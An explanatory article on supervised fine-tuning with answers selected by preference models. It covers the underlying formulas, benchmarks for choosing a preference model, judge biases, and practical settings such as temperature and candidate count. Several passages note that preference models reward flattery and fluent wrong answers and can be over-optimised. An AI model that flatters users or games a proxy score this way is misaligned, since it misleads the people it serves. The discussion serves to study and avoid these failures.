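# Supervised fine-tuning on preference-model outputs: making the data, training the model and checking it over time

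## What a preference model is and how its output becomes training data

A preference model is a program that predicts which of two answers to the same question people would prefer. Many papers call it a reward model. Developers of chat assistants use its predictions to make training text. Usually, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the developers train the language model further on the highest-scoring answer. This further training is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts a language model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The method saves time because people choose between answers much faster than they write them, and a preference model chooses faster still. However, a preference model only approximates human judgment, so the language model also learns any flaws in the answers that the preference model misses.

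### What a language model does and what SFT changes

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given "The quick brown fox", the model outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1, and a good model gives "jumps" a high probability. To produce a whole answer, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw involves chance, one prompt can yield many different answers to select from.

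Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses an enormous body of text to produce a model that continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Patel points out that the model may follow a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and the calendar.

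SFT keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the data. Each example is now a prompt *x* with an answer *y* of *T* tokens, and the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

To compute the loss for an answer, the training code takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. It then adds up these logarithms and flips the sign. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the average loss over all the examples. Using logarithms avoids very small numbers. The probabilities of nine tokens at 1/32,000 each multiply to about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, while their logarithms add up to about −93. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to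 answer users rather than imitate them.

The formula counts every token of every training answer as correct, so if an answer contains a wrong date or a needless compliment, training makes those more probable too. Because the formula has no term for quality, the developers can get the qualities they want only by choosing which answers to train on.

### Labelled pairs and the model that learns from them

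*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected judgments for an early assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate collection, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. A conversation typically gave about four comparisons, and the first batch had 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. The researchers dropped comparisons where the worker had expressed only the weakest degree of preference, and weighted the rest equally.

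Each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the rejected answer calls it "basically just physics". Most people would agree on that pair, but many pairs are harder to judge. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. They did not expect the workers to check facts much, and the workers often preferred answers with broken web links. A preference model trained on such data predicts which answer people choose after a fairly quick look, and that answer is not always true or useful.

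*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists two sources of labels besides people: language models, and simple rules such as treating the answer with more upvotes on a question-and-answer site as the preferred one.

To build the preference model, developers usually take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number, the score *r*. They train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

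$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. For each labelled pair the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

$$L_{\text{PM}} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

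If the chosen answer already scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.05 and training changes little. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31 and training raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

These formulas use only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Developers can check whether the predicted percentages are right. Bai and colleagues found that the percentages closely matched the workers' choices when they trained the preference model on helpfulness comparisons alone, but a model for both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident. This check covers only answers like those in the comparison data, and the same researchers found that scores became unreliable once training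 pushed them much higher.

### Three meanings of "preference-model outputs"

A classic preference model reads text and returns a number. Some newer judges are language models that write out a verdict on two answers, but that verdict isn't an answer to the user. So the text for fine-tuning on a preference model's outputs has to come from somewhere else.

The phrase most often means fine-tuning on answers that the preference model selected from a larger set of candidates, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Patel presents the preference model as a substitute for people picking the best answer in each group by hand. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the approach "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference training. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, also describes using their scores this way to build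 a dataset. A verifier, which is a check with a definite answer, can also do the selecting. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure as standard for training AI agents. On software tasks, it means discarding runs whose code fails the tests.

The phrase can also mean answers written by a model that developers had earlier trained against a preference model, usually by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise the scores of its own answers. A second model trained on those answers picks up the preferences indirectly, by imitating the first model, its teacher. Training on a stronger model's answers, called distillation, now supplies more SFT text than human writers do, and Lambert judges that it has "largely won". *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, names DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 as the main generators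 of its SFT data. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of such a teacher's style comes from a preference model. Selection is therefore the most common method in which a preference model works directly on the data, even though much current SFT text comes from teachers.

Finally, the outputs may be answers that a model has revised or labelled based on a preference judgment. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), written principles guide that judgment.

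### One prompt through the loop

For example, developers might give the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" to a saved model, the starting checkpoint, and have it generate four candidate responses. The preference model then scores each one. The scores below are invented, but they follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Candidate | Score | Predicted chance that people prefer A to it |
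|---|---|---|
| A. Compliments the question, says six minutes, suggests cold water afterwards | 1.4 | – |
| B. "About six minutes." | 0.4 | 73% |
| C. Says twelve minutes, in a friendly and confident tone | −0.6 | 88% |
| D. Describes the history of egg cookery and gives no time | −1.6 | 95% |

The developers keep A, discard the other answers, and add the prompt and A to the SFT dataset as one example. A real round does this for thousands of prompts. With 10,000 prompts and 16 candidates each, the preference model scores 160,000 answers and the developers keep 10,000. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of every token in those 10,000 answers. In the egg example, this includes the compliment as well as the six minutes and the cold water.

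The developers then compare the new model with the old one on prompts not used in selection or training. The answers are judged by people or by a held-out judge, which is a scorer that was never used to choose training data. If the new model is better, the next round can start from it, and the developers can use new comparisons of its answers to update the preference model. If it is worse in some area, they change the prompts, the selection or the data mix and tune again. Bai and colleagues updated their models and preference models roughly weekly for about five weeks, using reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

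### Measuring movement, and three kinds of drift

Each round moves the model away from where it began, and the usual measure of that movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a new model *p* and an old model *q*, it is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

For each answer the new model writes, we divide its probability under the new model by its probability under the old one. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, and it is zero when the models are identical. Suppose the old model opened half of its answers about eggs with a compliment, the new one opens 90% of them that way, and nothing else has changed. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, prefer the first order because it heavily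 penalizes answers that the old model would almost never have written.

A large divergence doesn't prove that training damaged the model, because improving a model also changes it. In Anthropic's reinforcement-learning runs, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence for much of training, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The divergence doesn't show in which direction the model changed, so three kinds of drift need separate tests.

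A preference model's scores can differ from people's real preferences. Some of that gap exists before any assistant is trained against the scores. Anthropic's preference models, for example, scored a fluent explanation of American elections that contained errors far higher than an admission of not knowing. Training then widens the gap. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted one preference model to each half, trained an assistant against the first model and scored it with the second. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores rose above the second's, so part of the apparent progress was specific to the first model, an effect called over-optimisation.

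The answers can also lose variety. Lambert describes how repeatedly training a model on its own text can narrow its output, so that rare facts and styles become less common and small mistakes grow. He associates the serious cases with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and thinks that human data, several teacher models, removal of duplicates and strong filters largely prevent them. The loop above has a filter but still trains one model on its own writing, so it is only partly protected. If the preference model scores compliments highly, filtering may even make the answers narrow faster.

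Behaviour can also change between versions without anyone noticing, because the preference score doesn't measure the change. After preference training by reinforcement learning, Anthropic's smaller models did worse on a wide range of standard language tests, while its two largest did better on most of them. The preference score would not have shown either change. Developers can find such a regression only by running the same broad tests on the old and new versions.

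### Where the method came from

The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where a statistician who cannot sample from a complicated target distribution samples from a simpler one and rejects the samples that fail a check. In the language-model version, as Lambert explains it, the current model supplies the samples, the preference model is the check, and the target is the distribution of good answers. The analogy is loose because the statistical procedure sets its acceptance rule so that the surviving samples follow the target exactly, while keeping the top-scoring candidate does not guarantee this.

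Selection was in use before anyone combined it with fine-tuning in this form. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built a question-answering system at OpenAI that could search the web. They had it write 4, 16 or 64 answers and return the one a preference model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, while a version trained by reinforcement learning against the same preference model won 58% of the time. Best-of-N didn't change the model, so the system had to write 64 answers again for every new question. Bai and colleagues (2022) used best-of-N, usually with 16 candidates, to show their crowdworkers better answers, and collected another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons this way. Lambert lists both projects as users of rejection sampling, but although both selected answers this way, neither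 team fine-tuned a model on them.

OpenAI fine-tuned text-davinci-002, a model it was offering to customers in 2022, partly on selected answers, but people selected them instead of a preference model. According to OpenAI's index of its models, which *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) summarises, the company used SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7. Many outsiders wrongly assumed that the model came from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). That recipe, which became the standard reference, was SFT on human demonstrations, then a preference model trained on comparisons, then reinforcement learning.

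The mistake mattered because researchers had noticed that text-davinci-002 kept giving the same few answers, and had attributed this to reinforcement learning. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, withdrew that explanation. Fine-tuning on highly rated samples might have caused the repetition, but the samples came from what Jan Leike of OpenAI called "a mix of previously trained models", so the new model may have copied the repetition from those models.

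In 2023, Dong and colleagues gave the name RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) to the version that uses a preference model as the selector. RAFT repeats the generating, ranking and fine-tuning in rounds. Meta's Llama 2 chat models, from the same year, were also trained on answers ranked by a preference model.

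## Choosing and testing the preference model

The preference model determines which answers the language model learns from, so developers choose and test it before they make any data. They can use a rubric, a model that gives one number, a language model that writes out a verdict, or several scorers together. Public benchmarks help narrow the choice, but they only roughly predict how good the trained language model will be. A small training trial on the developers' own prompts is a more direct test.

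### Types of preference model

A scalar preference model is trained with the Bradley–Terry formula and gives each answer one number. It needs the least compute of any type, because it runs only once per answer and the scores are enough to rank them all. Its main weakness is that the scores come with no explanation. If it gives long answers high scores, developers will notice only by comparing many scores, and they have to retrain it on new comparisons to change what it rewards.

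A generative judge is a language model that reads two or more answers and writes which is better, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. Developers can change its standard by editing its instructions, and they can read any reasons it gives. But it takes far more computation. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons per prompt, though a knockout tournament needs only 15. Developers should show each pair in both orders, which doubles these numbers, because the order can change the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families compare pairs of answers in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner after the answers swapped places. Those judges date from 2024 and newer ones may be more consistent, but the check is easy to run. If the verdict changes with the order, developers can count the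 pair as a tie, though they lose any real preference the judge had.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge scores separately. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), judges marked medical answers from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. Developers can use the separate marks to see why an answer won and to give accuracy more weight than style. But someone has to write the criteria, often for each type of prompt, and anything missing from the list earns no marks. A rubric also doesn't remove the judge's biases. In this study, judges ranked their own answers too high with or without the rubric.

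Developers can also combine several scorers, but this multiplies the computation and may improve accuracy only slightly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a group of language-model judges agreed with 68.6% of human votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge. Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges but leaves the errors they share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's wordiness correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Combining such judges would still produce scores that depend too much on length.

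### Testing on labelled pairs and on the model's own answers

The basic test is to run the preference model on labelled pairs that it did not see in training, and count how often it scores the chosen answer higher. People disagree about many pairs, so even a good preference model falls well short of 100%. Frick and colleagues tested preference models on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The best scalar model agreed with 66.6% of the votes that were not ties.

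It is better to report the preference model's accuracy separately for clear and close pairs, because a single percentage doesn't show how hard the pairs were. Suppose that 60% of the test pairs have a clear winner and the model gets 90% of those right, while the other 40% are near-ties and it does no better than guessing. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%, or 74%. But several answers from one model to the same prompt are often much alike, so during selection the preference model would mostly compare near-ties and be right less than 74% of the time.

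When two answers are equally good, a preference model should score them about equally. *RewardBench 2* tests this with 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose it gives "red" 2.1, "green" 1.8 and "brown" −0.5. The gap between "green" and "brown" is 2.3 and the spread between "red" and "green" is 0.3, so the model gets the further credit. If "red" scored 5.0 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the spread would be 3.2, which is larger than the gap. A small spread lets developers see that two answers are equally good and choose between them at random.

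The test should also use the kinds of prompts and answers that the preference model will score in the real pipeline. For tasks with checkable answers, Frick and colleagues generated 32 answers per prompt from a single model and dropped prompts where almost all the answers were right or almost all were wrong. They then measured how often the top-scored answer was correct as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. This rate rises if the preference model is useful. Some well-known preference models failed a simpler version of the test on short Python programs. One with 340 billion parameters picked the correct program over an incorrect one 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Developers would do better to select code with unit tests. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that average accuracy can also hide errors among the very highest scores, on which selection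 depends.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Except in the ties category, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The top model in the published results, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model called Skywork-Reward-V2, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

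To test whether these scores matter in practice, the benchmark's developers had 113 preference models each pick the best of 16 answers (best-of-N selection) on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picked answers was 0.87. The benchmark was much less predictive when they trained models against 17 preference models with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Preference models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good results, while some high scorers gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the model in training or had learned from different prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also uses best-of-N selection, so the 0.87 correlation is more relevant to it than the PPO result. But that correlation was measured on the selected answers and may not hold for models fine-tuned on them.

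Frick and colleagues tested trained models directly when they built their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They had one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they scored the answers with nine well-regarded preference models. For each preference model, they labelled the top-scored answer "chosen" and a lower-ranked answer "rejected". They then trained one copy of the language model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

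The best copy scored 1216 and the untouched model 1178, so people would prefer the best copy about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the model they started from. One of those four was trained using the 340-billion-parameter preference model. A developer could choose a popular, high-scoring preference model, pay for the training run and get no improvement.

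PPE's measurements had a correlation of 0.77 with the final human ratings, while scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. But with only nine models, the true value for PPE could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also found that a preference model's results in its weakest areas predicted those ratings better than its average did. Their explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. This gives developers a reason to look at the lowest score in a benchmark table before the average.

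Both benchmarks mostly assume that one answer is best for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a preference model can follow what a particular user asks for. It has 1,097 items, each with four answers that differ in style, such as how formal, brief or technical they are. Each answer has its own prompt, for which it is the best of the four. In one item, all four answers explain armed robbery. The short formal one fits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long casual one fits a request for a safety talk to teenagers.

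On RMGAP, the best of 24 preference models got 69.97% of pairs right. When the models had to pick the right answer out of four, the best result was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. Selecting training data resembles this harder test, but usually with more than four candidates. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice and checked whether the ranking of the four answers stayed the same. The best scalar model kept its ranking on 58% of items. Qwen3-235B, a much larger generative judge, was as accurate as that model when it ranked all four answers at once, but kept its ranking on only 16%. Language models wrote the prompts and answers. Zhou and Li did not train any models with these judges, so it is unknown whether a judge with a high RMGAP score produces a better assistant.

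### The scaling study of generative judges

Judges that reason before giving a verdict tend to be more accurate, which seems a good reason to choose one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Raychev, Lile and Rafailov tested whether these judges also train better models. They studied creative writing, where no verifier exists. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

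The reference judge then labelled more pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some judges by SFT to give only a verdict, and others to reason first, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. They then used each judge to train a story-writing model by online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of stories, the judge picks the better of each pair, and the model is trained on that choice. The reference judge rated the results on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess.

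At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge on human-written stories more often than answer-only judges did. Yet the answer-only judges produced the better writing model in seven of eight matched settings, and their lead in peak rating averaged 126 Elo points across all eight. Models trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains by the end of training, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained by answer-only judges. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better writing model than a later version with 82.3%. Larger judges generally produced better writing models, even when the judge was larger than the model it trained. For a 4-billion-parameter writing model, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak rating from 1488 to 1719.

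The study gives good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set can rank judges in the wrong order for training, but weaker evidence that answer-only judges are better in general. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning, and the reference judge was itself an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family. A different Qwen3 judge compared the best outputs and chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only side began with the same line. Online DPO also differs from a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where all the candidates come from one fixed checkpoint and the judge scores less unfamiliar text.

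### Self-preference and preference leakage

A generative judge can also write answers, and it may rate its own higher than their quality deserves, a bias called self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared each judge's average score for its own answers with its average score for other models' answers. The raw gap ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

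Ansari and colleagues measured how much models favour their own answers by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. If the other seven judges place an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it places it fourth, the bias is +1. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

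Part of such a gap may come from shared mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong fact will repeat it in its own answers and, as a judge, accept it in anyone's. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. They measured how often it voted for its own wrong answer, then subtracted how often it voted for another model's wrong answer put in its place. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. Some judges kept a large bias. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Asking judges to reason first did not help consistently. The cause makes little difference when selecting training data, because either way the judge keeps wrong answers that resemble its own.

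The effect extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge gave answers from its own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave the same answers. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points by this measure. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi hardly biased at all, because Qwen's answers were stronger. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since a judge gave each token of same-family text about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families.

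This bias matters most when the candidates come from several models, because the judge will keep too many from models related to it. If all the candidates come from one model, an equal bonus for each doesn't change their ranking. The judge may still pick the most familiar-sounding candidate each time, which would make the training data more uniform.

Preference leakage is a related problem that appears after training, when a judge overrates a model trained on data written by a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies against one another.

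Li and colleagues measured how far a related judge raised a copy's win rate above the average from the related and unrelated judges, as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives a win rate of 60% and the unrelated one gives 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 20%. The table shows results for Mistral-7B fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o or Gemini, except in the second row, where a fine-tuned Mistral wrote the answers.

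| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The amount of leakage varied with the models involved, and there was almost none between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The training method also made a large difference. SFT gave the 23.6%, while DPO on pairs labelled by the same models gave 5.2%, perhaps because SFT copies the whole answer, including its style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style before judging, leakage between the GPT and Gemini copies fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling the judge to avoid bias didn't help. Correcting its verdicts with a separate set of labelled examples worked best and cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8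 to 7.3.

Developers can test for both problems by having an unrelated judge score the same answers and checking a sample against human labels. This held-out judge should come from a different family than the preference model and any model that wrote training data. If the lead in the related judge's scores shrinks when the answers are rewritten in a neutral style, style was part of the cause.

### Comparing top-scored answers with random ones

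A small trial can show whether a particular preference model will improve a particular language model, which none of these tests can do. The developers generate several answers to each prompt and make two datasets, one with the top-scored answer to each prompt and one with a randomly chosen answer. They fine-tune one copy of the starting checkpoint on each dataset, with the same settings and number of examples, and compare both copies with the checkpoint on new prompts. Lambert provides code for this comparison on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The developers need the random copy because fine-tuning on a model's own answers can change its scores even without any selection. If the top-scored copy does not beat the random copy, the preference model has added nothing on that data.

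| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scored copy beats random copy, and both beat the checkpoint | The preference model adds useful information | Run a larger round |
| The copies tie, and both beat the checkpoint | The extra training helped, but the selection did not | Try another preference model, or save its cost and select at random |
| The copies and the checkpoint all tie | The candidates are too alike, or the preference model cannot separate them | Check whether better answers exist among the candidates |
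| Random copy beats top-scored copy | The preference model rewards something harmful | Read the top-scored answers, looking for padding, flattery and errors |
| Top-scored copy beats random copy, but both are worse than the checkpoint | Selection helps, but the training does damage | Change the prompts or the training settings |
| Top-scored copy wins according to a judge, but not according to people or a verifier | The judge may share the preference model's biases | Use an unrelated judge |

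Small differences between models can be due to chance. With 1,000 test questions and about 70% of answers correct, two equally good models will often differ by 2 or 3 percentage points, and only a gap of at least about 4 points is convincing. Repeating the trial with a new random selection shows how much the results vary. Developers should also look at each type of prompt separately, since a gain in mathematics can hide a loss in writing in the overall score.

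When the copies tie on a task with checkable answers, developers can look for the reason in the candidates. Suppose a random candidate is correct 50% of the time and the top-scored candidate 52% of the time. If 80% of the prompts have at least one correct candidate, good answers were available and the preference model failed to pick them. If only 53% do, even a perfect preference model would have beaten random choice by only 3 points, and the developers need more varied candidates. Lambert suggests changing the number of candidates and the randomness of generation, then repeating both trials. He also suggests trying a smaller language model, which takes less compute and shows whether selection can improve a weak model or only chooses among answers that are already good.

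## Generating candidate answers and selecting which to keep

Once a small trial has shown that a preference model helps, developers can make the full dataset. They have to choose the prompts, generate and score candidate answers, decide which to keep, remove near-copies and read a sample by hand. Each extra candidate takes about as much compute as the one before but adds less, and 4 to 16 per prompt give most of the benefit. The selection rule needs as much care as the number of candidates, because some common rules fill the dataset with easy prompts.

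### Choosing the prompts

The easiest prompts to find are those from the model's first SFT stage. Lambert warns that re-using all of them can cause some overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning to generalise from them. The mix of topics also affects the result. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, reports that too many long reasoning examples made the model worse at following instructions. Its developers adjusted the shares of long reasoning, direct answers and instruction-following several times before settling on a mix.

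Developers also need to remove prompts that overlap with their evaluation benchmarks, or the new model's scores will overstate its ability. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) used software to check each training prompt against the benchmark questions for shared runs of 8 or 13 words and for similar meaning. If the overlap passed a set level, a language model checked whether the prompt revealed the test question.

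A pilot run with a few candidates per prompt shows how hard each prompt is for the model. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), a project on AI for robots, classed a prompt as easy if all its candidates were correct, uncertain if only some were, and hard if none were. The developers trained on the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar rule for selecting bug-fixing tasks. A task went into the SFT data if at least 4 of 8 candidate fixes were close enough to the known fix, and the developers saved many of the harder tasks for reinforcement learning.

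Leaving out the hardest prompts makes sense with a verifier, because a prompt without a correct candidate has no answer worth keeping. A preference model scores one candidate highest even if all of them are wrong, so developers who use one need another way to find the prompts that the generating model cannot answer, such as checking a sample by hand.

### Temperature, length limits and tasks with many steps

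Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the candidates are. Before it writes a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score *z*. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the formula that turns these scores into probabilities at temperature τ:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

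If three tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first token's probability to 87% and reduces the third's to below 2%. Raising it to 1.3 changes them to 60% and 13%. If the temperature is too low, the candidates are nearly identical and the preference model has little to choose from. If it is too high, many candidates contain mistakes or stop making sense.

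The best temperature can change during training. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, had Meta's chat models write up to 100 answers per prompt at different temperatures, and recorded the highest preference score in each group. For a model that had already had preference training, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 with 10 to 100 answers per prompt. They concluded that developers should readjust the temperature as the model changes. A likely reason is that preference training concentrates probability on fewer answers, and a higher temperature spreads it out again. But they chose the temperature by preference score, so developers who copy the method should also check that people like the winning answers.

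The length limit also affects which answers are kept. A model that trains on cut-off answers may learn to stop mid-sentence, so it is best to discard them before scoring. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, set a limit of 2,048 tokens and accepted only completed answers. If many answers hit the limit, raising it is better than discarding them, because the longest answers often belong to the hardest prompts.

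Long tasks need a different approach because one late mistake can spoil an otherwise correct run. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on tasks made of several smaller ones, with a verifier for each part. When a part failed, the method restored the conversation and files to their earlier state and retried only that part, up to a set number of times. If a task has five parts and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, restarting the whole task after each failure takes an average of about 16 attempts at individual parts, while retrying only the failed part takes about 7. The method needs a reliable check after every part, which a preference model trained on complete answers may not provide.

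### How much each extra candidate adds

To estimate the benefit of a larger N, we can assume that the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected score of the best of N candidates, in standard deviations above the average, is

$$E_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \, dx$$

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one candidate scores below *x*. The formula counts the N ways one candidate can score *x* while the other N − 1 score below it. The table gives the results, two other quantities explained below, and the number of tokens the model must generate for 50,000 prompts with 500-token answers.

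| N | Expected best score (standard deviations) | Highest possible win rate against a single answer | Largest possible KL divergence (nats) | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 25 million |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 | 100 million |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 | 400 million |
| 64 | 2.34 | 98% | 3.17 | 1.6 billion |

Going from 1 candidate to 4 adds 1.03 standard deviations to the expected best score, going from 4 to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds only 0.58. Returns diminish because a new candidate helps only if it beats all the earlier ones. The 17th candidate has a 1 in 17 chance of being the best so far, and the 65th has a 1 in 65 chance. A late candidate that is the best so far usually improves on the previous best by a small margin, because very high scores are rare.

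Touvron and colleagues saw the same general pattern in real scores, although these do not follow the bell curve exactly. As they raised N from 1 to 100, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed the same. They treated the gap between the two as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best answer. To choose N, developers can generate 64 candidates for each of a few hundred of their own prompts, plot the highest score against N, and pick the value at which the curve starts to flatten.

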